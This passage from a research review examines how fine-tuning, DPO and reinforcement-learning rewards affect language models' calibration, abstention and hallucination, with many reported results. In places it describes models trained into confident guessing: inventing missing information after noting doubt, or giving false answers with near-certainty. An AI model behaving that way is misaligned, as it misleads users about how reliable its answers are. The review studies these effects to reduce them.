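Removing unfamiliar claims from the training data improved truthfulness in all 32 comparisons, across every data mixture tested. It reduced informativeness in all 16 comparisons for Llama but in only five of 16 for Qwen, perhaps because fewer of the training facts were initially unfamiliar to Qwen, the larger model.

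*Stick to What You Know* (Becker, Kemmler and colleagues, 2026) applied UNITcut to Qwen3-4B and asked the model for biographies of 500 people. The share of supported claims was 45%, up from 36% after ordinary fine-tuning. This gain did not come from abstention. The model refused three times, compared with four after ordinary fine-tuning, so it still almost never declined to write about someone it knew little about.

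Becker and colleagues also designed a stricter filter, Recall Rewrite. They gave the untuned model five differently worded questions about each claim, sampled two answers to each, and kept the claim only if the model recalled it consistently. If too little remained, they replaced the training answer with a refusal. The tuned model refused to write 252 of the 500 biographies, and 56% of the claims in the rest were supported. Going by the published percentages, unsupported claims fell from about 9,000 to 2,000, while supported ones fell from 5,061 to 2,561. Almost all the refusals were for people about whom the ordinarily tuned model had made false claims, so most withheld little reliable information.

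### Keeping the claims and listing the doubtful ones

Wu and colleagues' second method, UNITref, leaves the training answer unchanged and adds a list of the claims the model is unsure of. In one example, the answer says that Paris is the capital of France, has the Eiffel Tower and has a population of two million. UNITcut deletes the population, while UNITref keeps it and adds a note that the model is unsure of that figure. The note expresses confidence in the whole answer if no claim is uncertain, and doubt about most of it if more than ten are.

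This training had no statistically significant effect on the truthfulness or informativeness of the answers. The lists matched the model's internal uncertainty fairly well. Wu and colleagues measured this by balanced accuracy, which averages the share of uncertain claims that the model listed and the share of certain claims that it left off. The models scored between 57% and 72%, where chance is 50%.

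The lists were much worse at identifying false claims, with a balanced accuracy of 50% to 55%. Part of the problem was the uncertainty estimates, whose balanced accuracy seldom exceeded 65% even with the best possible cutoff. The method therefore added a faithful list of the claims the model was uncertain about without making the answers worse, but a reader who checked only those claims would miss many errors.

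### How instruction tuning changes confidence

Nearly every model people use has had general instruction training, and that training determines how much uncertainty is left for a factuality intervention to preserve. Huang and colleagues found in *The Alignment Paradox* that five tuned models made 10 to 35 times as many near-certain errors (wrong answers with an average token probability of at least 95%) as their base versions.

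The tuned models also gave many more right answers with near-certainty, so the number of near-certain errors alone doesn't show that their confidence became less reliable. The last column below uses the paper's counts to correct for this.

| Model | ECE, base → tuned | Share of near-certain answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 0.097 → 0.378 | 4% → 25% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.042 → 0.400 | 3% → 26% |
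| Qwen3-14B | 0.066 → 0.371 | 4% → 23% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 0.018 → 0.262 | 3% → 11% |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 0.017 → 0.264 | 3% → 11% |

If the probabilities were well calibrated, at most 5% of near-certain answers would be wrong. All five base models met this standard, but none of the tuned models did.

The paper's tables are inconsistent on whether tuning also made the models less accurate. In the main comparison, Mistral-7B's accuracy falls from 52.3% to 41.6%, but in a breakdown by benchmark, the figures for the same two versions of the model imply a rise from 36% to 48%. A rise in accuracy would be a clearer warning, since a developer would see the model improve while near-certain errors increased. Both tables show near-certain errors rising at least tenfold.

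To find out which stage of training increases near-certain errors, Huang and colleagues tested successive versions of Tulu 3, an openly documented model built on LLaMA-3.1-8B. The number of these errors rose from 63 in the base model to 258 after supervised fine-tuning, 621 after DPO and 852 after a final stage of reinforcement learning. Answers were about three tokens long at every stage, so length can't explain the increase. The share of near-certain answers that were wrong rose more slowly, from 4% to 8%, 12% and 13%.

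Studies using other measures of confidence found similar results. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) asked models for their confidence in three ways and found that tuned models were worse calibrated than base models, regardless of chat format. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense add that tuned models are more confident in an answer presented as their own than in the same answer from a user.

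Some of the base model's better signal survives tuning. Miao and Ungar built steering vectors for confidence from base models and found that the vectors also worked in the tuned versions. *BaseCal* (2026) uses signals from the base model to correct the tuned model's confidence. Software with access to both models can therefore partly correct the tuned model's confidence, but this helps people who see only the text if the software passes the correction on to them.

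### Remedies that lost right answers

Huang and colleagues tried five remedies on LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct without retraining it. Two of them cost many right answers:

- A prompt telling the model to admit uncertainty removed 5.6% of the near-certain errors but lost 35% of the right answers. On Qwen3-8B, as described earlier, a similar prompt made the model hedge or abstain on far more of its errors, at about the same cost.
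- Asking the model to review its own answer removed 4.9% of the errors and lost 19% of the right answers. On LLaMA-3.1-8B, only 1.9% of right answers survived the review.

The other three methods (DoLa, voting among repeated answers, and rejecting high-entropy answers) kept at least 97% of right answers but removed at most 8.3% of the errors. Voting failed because, for 68% of their near-certain errors, the tuned models gave the same false name when asked again.

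Because these remedies had little effect, the researchers changed the training. They blame DPO's loss, which keeps rewarding a wider gap between the two answers even when the model has no information about the subject. Their version stops rewarding a wider gap beyond a limit, which is lower where the original model was less certain.

The limit mattered only in long training runs. After one pass through the preference data, Mistral-7B made 1,630 near-certain errors with standard DPO and 1,591 with the limit. After eight passes, it made 2,409 with standard DPO, at 43.8% accuracy, and 1,559 with the limit, at 47.6% accuracy. Even with the limit, expected calibration error (ECE) rose from 0.279 after one pass to 0.332 after eight. The method prevented some of the harm from overtraining but did not restore the base model's calibration.

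### Does all supervised fine-tuning damage confidence scores?

*Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) found more mixed results. It fine-tuned six models on translation, answering questions about a passage, and mathematical word problems, then tested 12 confidence scores based on token probabilities or on agreement between repeated outputs. Of the 216 combinations of model, task and score, 112 got worse (43 of them by a statistically significant amount) and 104 got better (47 of them by a statistically significant amount).

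In one of its examples, a model was asked whether lightning ever strikes twice in the same place. Before fine-tuning, it correctly said yes, with a confidence score of 0.39. After fine-tuning, it wrongly said no, with a score of 0.70.

The study evaluates scores by the prediction–rejection ratio (PRR), which it calls calibration. But PRR measures only how well the scores rank good answers above bad ones, so the results are compatible with the large calibration losses in instruction-tuned models.

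The even split between better and worse may also be partly an artefact. Token entropy is high when a model is unsure, so it has to be reversed before it can serve as a confidence score. In all 18 combinations of model and task, the change in PRR for token entropy is nearly equal and opposite to the change for token probability (for example, −0.638 and +0.626 for one model on passage questions), as one would expect if the entropy scores had not been reversed. For token probability alone, PRR improved in 13 of the 18 combinations, and four of the five exceptions were on mathematics.

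The comparison also starts from base models whose outputs weren't yet attempts at the task, which makes their scores hard to interpret. Between the first and last passes of training, 110 of 216 combinations got worse, but only two of those changes were significant. Narrow fine-tuning therefore doesn't reliably ruin the ranking of answers, and we can't assume that supervised fine-tuning in itself causes the much larger losses from general instruction training.

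### Training a model to say it is unsure

If training a model on plain answers to questions it couldn't answer teaches it to guess, changing those answers should teach it to abstain. Huang, Xu and colleagues did this with a method called ConfQA. They asked Llama-3.1-70B simple questions from DBpedia, a database of facts about people, places and works. They then trained it to give the correct answer to the questions it had got right and to say "I am unsure about the answer" to the ones it had got wrong.

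Suppose one question is when the Suez Canal opened. If the model replies 1869, which is correct, the training target is 1869, but if it replies 1867, the target is "I am unsure about the answer". In both cases a system prompt tells the model to answer only if it is confident, and people use the tuned model with the same prompt. About 3,000 such examples were enough.

| Benchmark | Right | Abstained | Wrong | Right answers lost |
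|---|---|---|---|---|
| DBpedia | 52.0% → 31.5% | 22.0% → 63.3% | 26.0% → 5.2% | 39% |
| IMDB | 44.8% → 32.5% | 34.2% → 63.3% | 21.0% → 4.2% | 27% |
| SimpleQA | 20.0% → 4.9% | 44.1% → 93.1% | 35.9% → 2.1% | 76% |
| CRAG | 58.7% → 39.4% | 15.6% → 56.2% | 25.7% → 4.4% | 33% |

According to the paper's summary, hallucinations fell from 20–40% to below 5%, which is accurate except on DBpedia, where the rate was 5.2%. These are shares of all questions. Among the answers the model still gave, 14% were wrong on DBpedia and 30% on SimpleQA, so ConfQA makes the model's answers more trustworthy, but they are still far from certain.

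On DBpedia, the model avoided about one wrong answer for each right one it lost. If a wrong answer subtracts as many points as a right one adds, its score barely changes, from 26.0 to 26.3 points per 100 questions. On SimpleQA, it avoided more than two wrong answers for each right one it lost.

Much of the loss comes from the prompt. When the researchers ran the tuned model without it, the model got 49.9% of DBpedia questions right and 17.5% wrong. It made four fewer errors than the original model for each right answer it lost. Adding the prompt cut wrong answers by another 12 percentage points, but it also cut right answers by 18. The first abstentions were mostly on questions the model would have got wrong, but the later ones were not, as one would expect from a model that separates right from wrong answers only moderately well.

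### Adding hedges that match the model's consistency

Faithful Uncertainty Tuning, the method from Eikema and colleagues, keeps the model's answers but changes their wording. For each training question, it samples ten answers from the model and measures the share of the other nine that are consistent with each one. It then gives each answer a hedge that corresponds to its share and fine-tunes the model on all ten, without using the correct answer.

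Suppose the model gives 1867 four times, 1869 three times, and three other years once each. For each 1867 answer, three of the other nine agree, or 33%. For each 1869 answer, two of nine agree, or 22%, and for each of the remaining years none do. The method's scale from confidence to wording then gives these training targets:

- "It is somewhat doubtful that the Suez Canal opened in 1867" (four times)
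- "It is unlikely that the Suez Canal opened in 1869" (three times)
- "It is impossible that the Suez Canal opened in 1870", and likewise for the other two years

Since every sampled answer stays in the training set, the model should go on giving each year as often as before.

The method improved the match between wording and consistency. On the faithfulness score, where 0.5 means the two are unrelated, OLMo2 13B scored 0.52 on PopQA with an ordinary prompt, 0.58 when asked to express uncertainty, and 0.78 after tuning. The tuned model reached similar scores on two sets of questions it had not trained on. Accuracy fell by 0.4 to 3.6 percentage points, depending on the test and whether the hedge came inside the sentence or after it.

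That accuracy measure checks only whether the correct answer appears in the reply. "It is unlikely that the Suez Canal opened in 1869" would count as right, though most readers would take it as a reason to reject 1869. In 54% of its replies on PopQA, the tuned model described its own answer as "impossible" or "almost impossible". But a low share of agreement means that there is little support for an answer, not that the answer is false. The method allows other wording, which could fix this problem. With another set of hedges, from "highly improbable" to "definite", the model scored 0.80.

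Eikema and colleagues trained for honest wording separately from accuracy. *Think Through Uncertainty* (2026) found that joint training by reinforcement learning failed to produce meaningful calibration, which is a reason to train for them separately.

### What the reader is left with

The methods differ most in what the reader sees when the model is unsure. For a model that leans towards 1867, they would aim at replies like these:

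| Training | Reply | What the reader gets |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary supervised fine-tuning | "1867" | An answer |
| ConfQA | "I am unsure about the answer" | No answer |
| Faithful Uncertainty Tuning | "It is somewhat doubtful that the Suez Canal opened in 1867" | A qualified answer |
| UNITref | "1867", then a note that the year is uncertain | An answer and a warning |

ConfQA suits a reader who can't check an answer, or a program that will look it up elsewhere. A qualified answer is more useful to a reader who can check, because even a doubtful name or date gives them something to check. But the model has to qualify correct answers as rarely as possible, or readers will learn to ignore the qualifications.

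*What Models Know, How Well They Know It* (2026) measures how often a model trained to express uncertainty does so when its answer is right. Its method fine-tunes Llama 3.2-3B on correct answers, gives less weight to facts the model doesn't know, and adds an "I don't know" marker to the target if the model got the question wrong in all five attempts. On SciQ, a set of science questions, accuracy stayed at about 63%, and the model added the marker to only 3.7% of its right answers. With R-Tuning, an earlier method that bases the marker on a single attempt, the model added it to 44% of its right answers.

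Because the new method marked few answers on SciQ, it also missed most of its errors there. Based on the published rates, it marked about 22% of its wrong answers, compared with about 74% for R-Tuning. On HaluEval, a general set of questions, it marked about 56% of its wrong answers and 11% of its right ones.

The source of the training signal also limits which errors each method can teach a model to flag. If a model wrongly answers 1867 every time, Faithful Uncertainty Tuning teaches it to call the answer certain. ConfQA compares the answer with the correct year and teaches the model to say it is unsure. On new questions, though, ConfQA helps only if the model can recognize that it is likely to be wrong, and it may have no sign of this when its error is consistent.

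## Experiments with reinforcement learning

Supervised fine-tuning and DPO train a model on finished answers, whereas reinforcement learning scores answers that the model writes itself. The model has no target answers to imitate, so whether it learns to hedge or abstain depends on how hedging and abstaining affect the score.

### How a reward changes a model

Most of the experiments below use group relative policy optimization (GRPO). For each question, the model samples a group of answers, and each answer gets a reward $r_i$. Training then uses the advantage, which measures how far an answer's reward lies above or below the group's average:

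$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Each update raises the probability of answers with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of the rest. Clipping limits the size of an update, and many versions add a penalty for drifting too far from a frozen copy of the model.

Suppose a model answers the Suez Canal question eight times. It gives the right year twice, a wrong year four times and "I don't know" twice. If a right answer earns 1 and anything else earns −1, the two right answers get an advantage of 1.73 and the other six get −0.58. The update therefore penalizes "I don't know" as much as a wrong year. If none of the eight answers is right, they all earn the same reward and every advantage is zero. Under this reward, an abstention's advantage is never positive, and it is negative whenever another answer in the group is right.

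The same reward also pushes probability towards one answer. Suppose that, across a large set of questions that look alike to the model, its top answer is right 40% of the time, its second choice 35%, and five others 5% each. A model that picks answers in those proportions is right $0.4^2 + 0.35^2 + 5 \times 0.05^2$, or 29.5%, of the time. A model that always picks its top answer is right 40% of the time, so training on correctness favours giving that answer every time, even though it is wrong 60% of the time. Pretraining loss, by contrast, is lowest when the probabilities match how often each answer is right. After enough training on correctness alone, neither token probabilities nor repeated sampling would reveal the uncertainty. This argument doesn't cover the confidence a model states in words, which doesn't affect this reward.

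### Early evidence

OpenAI's calibration curves for GPT-4, described earlier, were early evidence that later training can make a model less well calibrated. That training used a reward model, a second model that learns from human choices to predict which of two answers people would prefer. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested whether such models favour confidence itself. They attached either a high or a low confidence score to the same response, and every reward model they tested tended to prefer the high-confidence version, though to varying degrees. They also found that models trained with human feedback overstated their confidence on all five datasets.

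If two sampled answers differ only in how confident they sound, a grader that prefers confidence would give the more confident one a higher reward. Training would then remove expressions of doubt without correcting any facts. A grader that checks only the answer doesn't have this bias, but it doesn't stop training from removing hedges either.

### Three kinds of training on the same data

Xie, Liu and Yao (2026), in *Know When You're Wrong*, trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct in three ways on 35,000 examples from the same seven benchmarks. They used supervised fine-tuning, GRPO with a reward for correctness, and DPO. On multiple-choice tasks, they took the model's confidence from the probability of its chosen label relative to the other labels. On open questions, they asked the model "Is this answer correct?" and computed

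$$\text{confidence} = \frac{P(\text{Yes})}{P(\text{Yes}) + P(\text{No})}$$

The table gives averages over all seven tasks, then the results for TriviaQA without supporting documents, the only task that tests recall of facts alone.

| Training | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC | TriviaQA accuracy | TriviaQA ECE | TriviaQA AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 78.2% | 0.163 | 0.806 | 54.2% | 0.255 | 0.829 |
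| Supervised | 82.0% | 0.034 | 0.879 | 52.5% | 0.050 | 0.908 |
| GRPO | 80.6% | 0.135 | 0.809 | 54.4% | 0.191 | 0.869 |
| DPO | 81.3% | 0.117 | 0.785 | 53.3% | 0.172 | 0.851 |

According to the paper's abstract, GRPO and DPO make confidence less reliable, but calibration error fell under both, and average AUROC got worse only under DPO. Xie and colleagues attribute the lower calibration error to higher accuracy, which narrows the gap between confidence and accuracy even if confidence doesn't change. That can't explain much of the improvement on TriviaQA, where accuracy hardly changed.

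After GRPO, the model's confidence had split between near 0% and near 100%, so it was too low for some answers and too high for others. The TriviaQA answers were sorted by confidence into ten equal groups. In the fifth group, 44% of answers were right under both supervised training and GRPO, but average confidence was 46% for the supervised model and 1% for the GRPO model. In the sixth group, the GRPO model was right 67% of the time, with average confidence of 96%.

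The untrained starting model had the same fault, which makes it hard to choose a cutoff. Raising the confidence cutoff from 10% to 90% increased the share of TriviaQA answers that fell below it only from 25% to 31%. After supervised training, the same change increased the share from 2% to 84%, so a developer could use the cutoff to set how cautious the system should be.

Qwen3-4B-Instruct had already been through reinforcement learning before the experiment, so the result is better evidence for a practical remedy, supervised training after reinforcement learning, than for the size of the original harm. The remedy also depends on the training examples. For trivia and mathematics, the researchers used correct answers that the model had written itself. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, training on the model's own solutions raised accuracy from 92.5% to 94.6%, while training on the solutions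 supplied with the dataset lowered it to 83.1%. Fine-tuning on facts that a model doesn't know, as in the ConfRAG experiment, is a different procedure and can have the opposite effect.

The test may also have been unfair to DPO. For trivia and mathematics, the rejected answer in each pair was an empty string, which teaches a model to prefer answering over not answering but doesn't teach it to tell right answers from wrong ones. All these confidence values are also probabilities that software can read, so better values don't mean that the model's ordinary replies contained more hedges.

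### Confidence before, during and after reasoning

Reasoning models write out steps before their final answer, so a program can read their confidence at several points. Li, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Shifts Confidence*, found that the best training method depends on which point the program reads. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on one set of maths problems using supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or on-policy distillation. In on-policy distillation, the model writes its own solutions and a larger model supplies target probabilities for each token.

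Their confidence measure is higher when the next-token distribution is more sharply peaked. They first measured it before the model had written anything and tested how well it predicted whether most of the model's sampled answers would be right. Later, they averaged it over each finished solution and took a vote among the most confident tenth of solutions. The table shows results averaged across four maths benchmarks.

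| Training | AUROC before reasoning | Accuracy, vote among all solutions | Accuracy, vote among most confident 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 0.594 | 46.2% | 46.4% |
| Supervised | 0.526 | 59.8% | 54.4% |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.320 | 57.4% | 62.8% |
| On-policy distillation | 0.644 | 58.5% | 53.5% |

Before reasoning, the reinforcement-learning model's confidence was worse than chance on all four benchmarks. After reasoning, this model was the only one of the three trained models whose confidence helped identify good solutions. Supervised training did best during reasoning. When a program stopped low-confidence solutions early, using 30% of the usual token budget, the supervised model's accuracy on a 2024 competition rose from 18.8% to 26.9%.

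An AUROC of 0.32 is still informative, because reversing the ranking would give 0.68, higher than any other model's score in the column. But a developer would need labelled problems to discover that the ranking should be reversed. The measure uses only the first token of the reply, so it may partly reflect how predictably a model begins its solutions.

The results from Li and colleagues don't contradict those from Xie and colleagues, who asked for a verdict on a finished answer. Li and colleagues measured only ranking, on mathematics, in one 7-billion-parameter model. Still, their results show that anyone who claims "reinforcement learning damages confidence" needs to specify which kind of confidence and when.

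### Reasoning training and unanswerable questions

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 datasets, including questions that nobody could answer as asked. One example is how much medicine to give a dog, given the dose per kilogram but not the dog's weight. Other questions contain false premises or have no known answer. The benchmark counts an explicit caveat or a request for clarification as an abstention, and its main measure is recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which the model abstains.

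Two models fine-tuned for reasoning abstained 24% less, on average, than the models they came from. They were worse at abstaining even in mathematics and science, which their training had emphasized. Giving them more tokens to reason with generally raised accuracy but lowered abstention further. Some models expressed uncertainty in their reasoning but then gave a definite final answer, often after inventing the missing information.

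The two models behind the 24% figure, DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B and s1.1, learned through supervised fine-tuning on reasoning written by other models, although the figure is often attributed to reinforcement learning. More direct evidence comes from Tülu 3, an openly documented model. Kirichenko and colleagues found that its final training stage, reinforcement learning with a reward for correct answers, reduced abstention. Earlier stages had increased it, except on questions with missing context. Huang and colleagues independently counted near-certain errors at each stage and found that these also rose in the final one.

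*Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, a follow-up from August 2025, found that reasoning models recognize internally whether a problem can be solved but fail to abstain when it can't. This suggests that the models retain a useful signal but don't act on it. However, a model could get better at detecting that a question lacks information without getting better at detecting that it has forgotten a fact.

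### Four rewards at 40% confidence

Researchers have tried to preserve uncertainty by changing the reward. Suppose a model's best answer to the canal question has a 40% chance of being right. The table gives the expected reward for answering plainly (counted as 100% confidence), for answering with a stated confidence of 40%, and for abstaining.

| Reward | Plain answer | Answer with "40%" | Abstention |
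|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness: 1 if right, −1 otherwise | −0.20 | −0.20 | −1.00 |
| Three-valued: 1 if right, 0 for abstaining, −1 if wrong | −0.20 | −0.20 | 0.00 |
| Stated target of 0.75: 1 if right, 0 for abstaining, −3 if wrong | −1.40 | −1.40 | 0.00 |
| Correctness plus Brier term | −0.20 | 0.16 | – |

Only the first reward makes a plain guess better than an abstention. The second and third favour abstaining, and only the fourth rewards the model for answering and saying how unsure it is.

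### A neutral score for abstaining

Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TruthRL*, compared the correctness reward with the three-valued one. In the group of eight answers above, the three-valued reward gives right answers an advantage of 1.51, abstentions 0.30 and wrong answers −0.90. Abstaining now gains whenever wrong answers in the group outnumber right ones, which corresponds to a confidence target of 0.5. (The paper describes every group containing a right answer as one that penalizes abstention, but its formula does so only when right answers outnumber wrong ones.)

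They trained on CRAG and also tested on three unfamiliar sets of factual questions: Natural Questions, HotpotQA and MuSiQue. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B without access to documents.

| Questions | Reward | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Attempted accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRAG | Before training | 40.1% | 44.5% | 15.4% | 47% |
| | Correctness | 42.8% | 57.2% | 0.0% | 43% |
| | Three-valued | 38.7% | 16.3% | 45.0% | 70% |
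| Unfamiliar sets | Before training | 29.5% | 55.9% | 14.6% | 35% |
| | Correctness | 34.7% | 65.3% | 0.0% | 35% |
| | Three-valued | 28.4% | 21.9% | 49.7% | 56% |

With the correctness reward, the model never abstained. The shares of right and wrong answers both rose on all four datasets. On CRAG, the model gave about three more right answers and about 13 more wrong ones per 100 questions. As in the ConfRAG experiment, the model expressed less uncertainty but did not become more factual.

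With the three-valued reward, the model gave 28 fewer wrong answers per 100 CRAG questions and between one and two fewer right ones. Qwen2.5-7B gave 39 fewer wrong answers but lost about six right ones, nearly a fifth of those it had given before.

The correctness-trained Llama attempts every question, so comparing the two models shows how well the one trained with the three-valued reward chose which questions to skip. On CRAG, that model gave 90% as many right answers as the Llama and 29% as many wrong ones. If its confidence followed two overlapping bell curves of equal width, one for right answers and one for wrong ones, this result would require an AUROC of about 0.91. On the unfamiliar sets, the same calculation gives 0.83, which is within the range of 0.70 to 0.85 that Yona and colleagues collected. The model apparently learned something specific about CRAG's questions, but much of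 the skill carried over to the unfamiliar sets.

It also carried over to school mathematics. On GSM8K, Llama's accuracy rose from 83.0% to 84.6%, and it abstained on only 2.7% of problems. R-Tuning, which uses supervised examples to teach models to abstain, made the same model abstain on 91.3% of them.

To assess calibration, Wei and colleagues grouped answers by the model's confidence. Training made the model more confident overall, but far fewer of its high-confidence answers were wrong.

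They also varied the reward for abstaining, using CRAG with documents supplied. A reward of $a$ sets the confidence target at $(1+a)/2$, so we can read the results as results for three different confidence targets.

| Reward for abstaining | Confidence target | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.25 | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 0.50 | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| +0.5 | 0.75 | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

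Wei and colleagues conclude that the neutral reward gives the best balance, but this depends on their score, which subtracts one point per error and so implies a target of 0.5. With a penalty of three points per error, the reward of +0.5 scores higher, at 3.1 points per 100 questions against −1.6 for the neutral reward. A developer who knows how heavily errors should count can set the reward accordingly.

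### Adding a Brier term

An abstention hides the model's best guess. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained models to give an answer along with a confidence $q$ between 0 and 1. With $c = 1$ for a right answer and $c = 0$ for a wrong one, the reward is

$$R = c - (q - c)^2$$

If the answer has probability $p$ of being right, the model does best by reporting $q = p$. Its expected reward is then $p - p(1-p) = p^2$, or 0.16 when $p$ is 40%. Because this reward rises with $p$, the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

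The correctness term is essential. With the Brier term alone, an answer given with an honest 40% confidence would score −0.24 on average, while a deliberately absurd answer given with 0% confidence would score a perfect 0. The scoring rule matters too, because if a logarithmic score replaced the Brier term, the honest answer would average about −0.27 even with the correctness term, and the absurd answer would still score 0. Damani and colleagues prove that the combined reward works for any proper scoring rule with bounded penalties, given enough weight on correctness.

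They trained Qwen2.5-7B on a version of HotpotQA that supplies paragraphs with each question but often leaves out the ones needed to answer it. They then tested it on six unfamiliar datasets covering trivia, science, mathematics and common sense. The last row is for the model trained for correctness, paired with a second 7-billion-parameter model that estimates whether each answer is right.

| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Unfamiliar accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
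|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Correctness | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Correctness plus Brier | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |
| Correctness, separate classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |

The correctness-trained model's calibration error equals its error rate, at 37% on HotpotQA and 46% elsewhere, and its AUROC is exactly at chance. A model that stated 100% confidence in every answer would get the same figures. Its calibration error on HotpotQA is lower than the original model's only because it gets more answers right.

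The comparison is somewhat harsh because nobody had trained that model to state a confidence, and the researchers obtained a number by adding a sentence to its finished reply. But prompting it to analyse its uncertainty first reduced its ECE on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34. The model trained with the Brier term had an ECE of 0.09 even when it skipped that analysis, so most of the benefit came from the reward.

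Accuracy fell by less than a point on HotpotQA and rose by about two points on the unfamiliar datasets. Training on mathematics gave similar results. Accuracy was 72.7% against 72.9%, and ECE was 0.10 against 0.26. This is good evidence that a model can become more accurate and better calibrated at the same time, although *Think Through Uncertainty* found that joint training failed in its experiments. The average gap of 21 points on unfamiliar questions is still large, and the model sometimes gave high confidence to answers that contradicted each other.

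### Training across confidence targets

In *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) first tried the scheme that Kalai and colleagues had proposed. Each prompt stated a randomly drawn confidence target $t$, and the model lost $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer. The scheme failed because Qwen3-4B abstained about equally often whatever the target, and too often even at a target of zero, where wrong answers carried no penalty.

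They then had the model state its confidence $p$ and used software to withhold any answer with $p$ below the target. At 40% confidence, the software would show the answer to a user with a target of 0.25 and replace it with "I don't know" for a user with a target of 0.75. Averaging the reward over all targets gives $2pc - p^2$, which is identical to the reward of Damani and colleagues.

The model trained on mathematics. The unfamiliar test was SimpleQA.

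| Model | Hard maths: accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC | SimpleQA: accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 29.1% | 0.632 | 0.715 | 6.2% | 0.821 | 0.561 |
| Correctness reward | 36.1% | 0.560 | 0.786 | – | – | – |
| Confidence reward | 39.5% | 0.177 | 0.902 | 5.8% | 0.459 | 0.704 |

The calibration error is a smoothed version of ECE that avoids bins. The correctness reward raised accuracy by seven points and lowered calibration error by seven, which implies that average stated confidence stayed at about 92%. The model remained overconfident, but the correctness reward did not add to its overconfidence, as one did in the HotpotQA experiment. The confidence reward removed most of the overconfidence without reducing accuracy.

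Wu and colleagues describe the result on SimpleQA as a transferable skill and note that the 4-billion-parameter model's calibration error, 0.459, is close to Gemini 2.5 Pro's 0.451. After training on mathematics, the model was better at ranking its factual answers by confidence, but its confidence was still far too high. It was right 6% of the time, so a calibration error of 0.459 means it stated about 50% confidence on average. A program that stated 0% confidence for every answer would have an error of only 0.058.

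### Training or filtering afterwards

A developer could instead leave the answering model unchanged and train a separate component to decide which answers to show. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues, October 2026) compared the two approaches on Qwen3-14B. For a confidence target $\tau$, a right answer scored $1-\tau$, a wrong one $-\tau$, and an abstention zero. At a target of 0.65, an answer with a 40% chance of being right therefore has an expected score of −0.25.

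The experiments covered four versions of reinforcement learning with this kind of reward. The simplest filtering method was to ask the original model whether its answer was true and calibrate the resulting probability on 500 questions. A more elaborate method trained a selector on 8,000 of the model's answers, labelled right or wrong, and then calibrated it in the same way. The results are averages over two targets, 0.65 and 0.85, that none of the training had used.

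| Method | TriviaQA coverage | Attempted accuracy | Score | NQ-Open coverage | Attempted accuracy | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, target in prompt | 79.4% | 57.1% | −0.141 | 57.1% | 25.9% | −0.279 |
| Best reinforcement learning | 27.6% | 77.9% | 0.009 | 10.0% | 51.5% | −0.023 |
| Simple filter | 20.2% | 77.0% | 0.024 | 10.7% | 36.4% | −0.031 |
| Learned selector | 30.9% | 85.5% | 0.042 | 9.5% | 57.0% | −0.012 |
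| Always abstaining | 0% | – | 0 | 0% | – | 0 |

Reinforcement learning taught the model to abstain, but on TriviaQA it scored no better than the simple filter, which answered more questions and got more of them right. On NQ-Open, which neither approach had trained on, every method scored below a program that never answers. Exact-match grading made all the methods look worse than they were. Human reviewers checked 150 responses and found that 40 marked as wrong were right.

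The experiment also suggests why models struggle to learn stated targets. If every response in a group attempts an answer, a higher target subtracts the same amount from each reward and the advantages don't change, so the model learns about the target only from groups that mix attempts with abstentions. When Terven and colleagues raised the target in the prompt from 0.65 to 0.85, coverage on TriviaQA fell by about two points, whether or not the training reward had depended on the target. This is consistent with the failure Wu and colleagues saw.

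The differences between the four versions were too uncertain to establish that any of them helped. Each run used 504 questions, compared with 2,000 for the selector, and results varied widely between runs. TruthRL used a different setup and got much larger gains over its starting model. These experiments therefore don't show how well reinforcement learning works in general.

On familiar questions, neither approach has been consistently better. The selector did better on TriviaQA, and in Damani and colleagues' experiments the separate classifier ranked maths answers better than the Brier-trained model, with an AUROC of 0.78 against 0.67. On HotpotQA, the Brier-trained model was slightly ahead of the classifier in both ranking and calibration. On unfamiliar questions, the Brier-trained model ranked answers better, with an AUROC of 0.68 against 0.58 after training on HotpotQA and 0.60 against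 0.55 after training on mathematics. A developer with labelled examples of the questions users will ask can reasonably start with a filter like the selector, which takes less compute to train and can't make the underlying model less honest. The filter can withhold an answer or attach a confidence score to it, but it doesn't change the wording of the answers it lets through, so an error can remain unhedged.

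## How benchmarks, automatic judges and people score hedged answers

A scoring rule can influence a model even if no one uses it as a training reward. Developers compare versions of a model by their benchmark scores and tend to keep the best-scoring one, so the behaviors that benchmarks reward will accumulate from version to version.

### Which benchmarks credit "I don't know"

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, read the grading rules of ten popular benchmarks to find out what they reward. The ten came from four leaderboards as of mid-2025. HELM Capabilities listed five and the Open LLM Leaderboard six, with three in common, and SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam each had their own leaderboard.

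| Benchmarks | Grading | Credit for "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA, MMLU-Pro, MuSR | Multiple choice | None |
| BIG-Bench Hard | Multiple choice or exact match | None |
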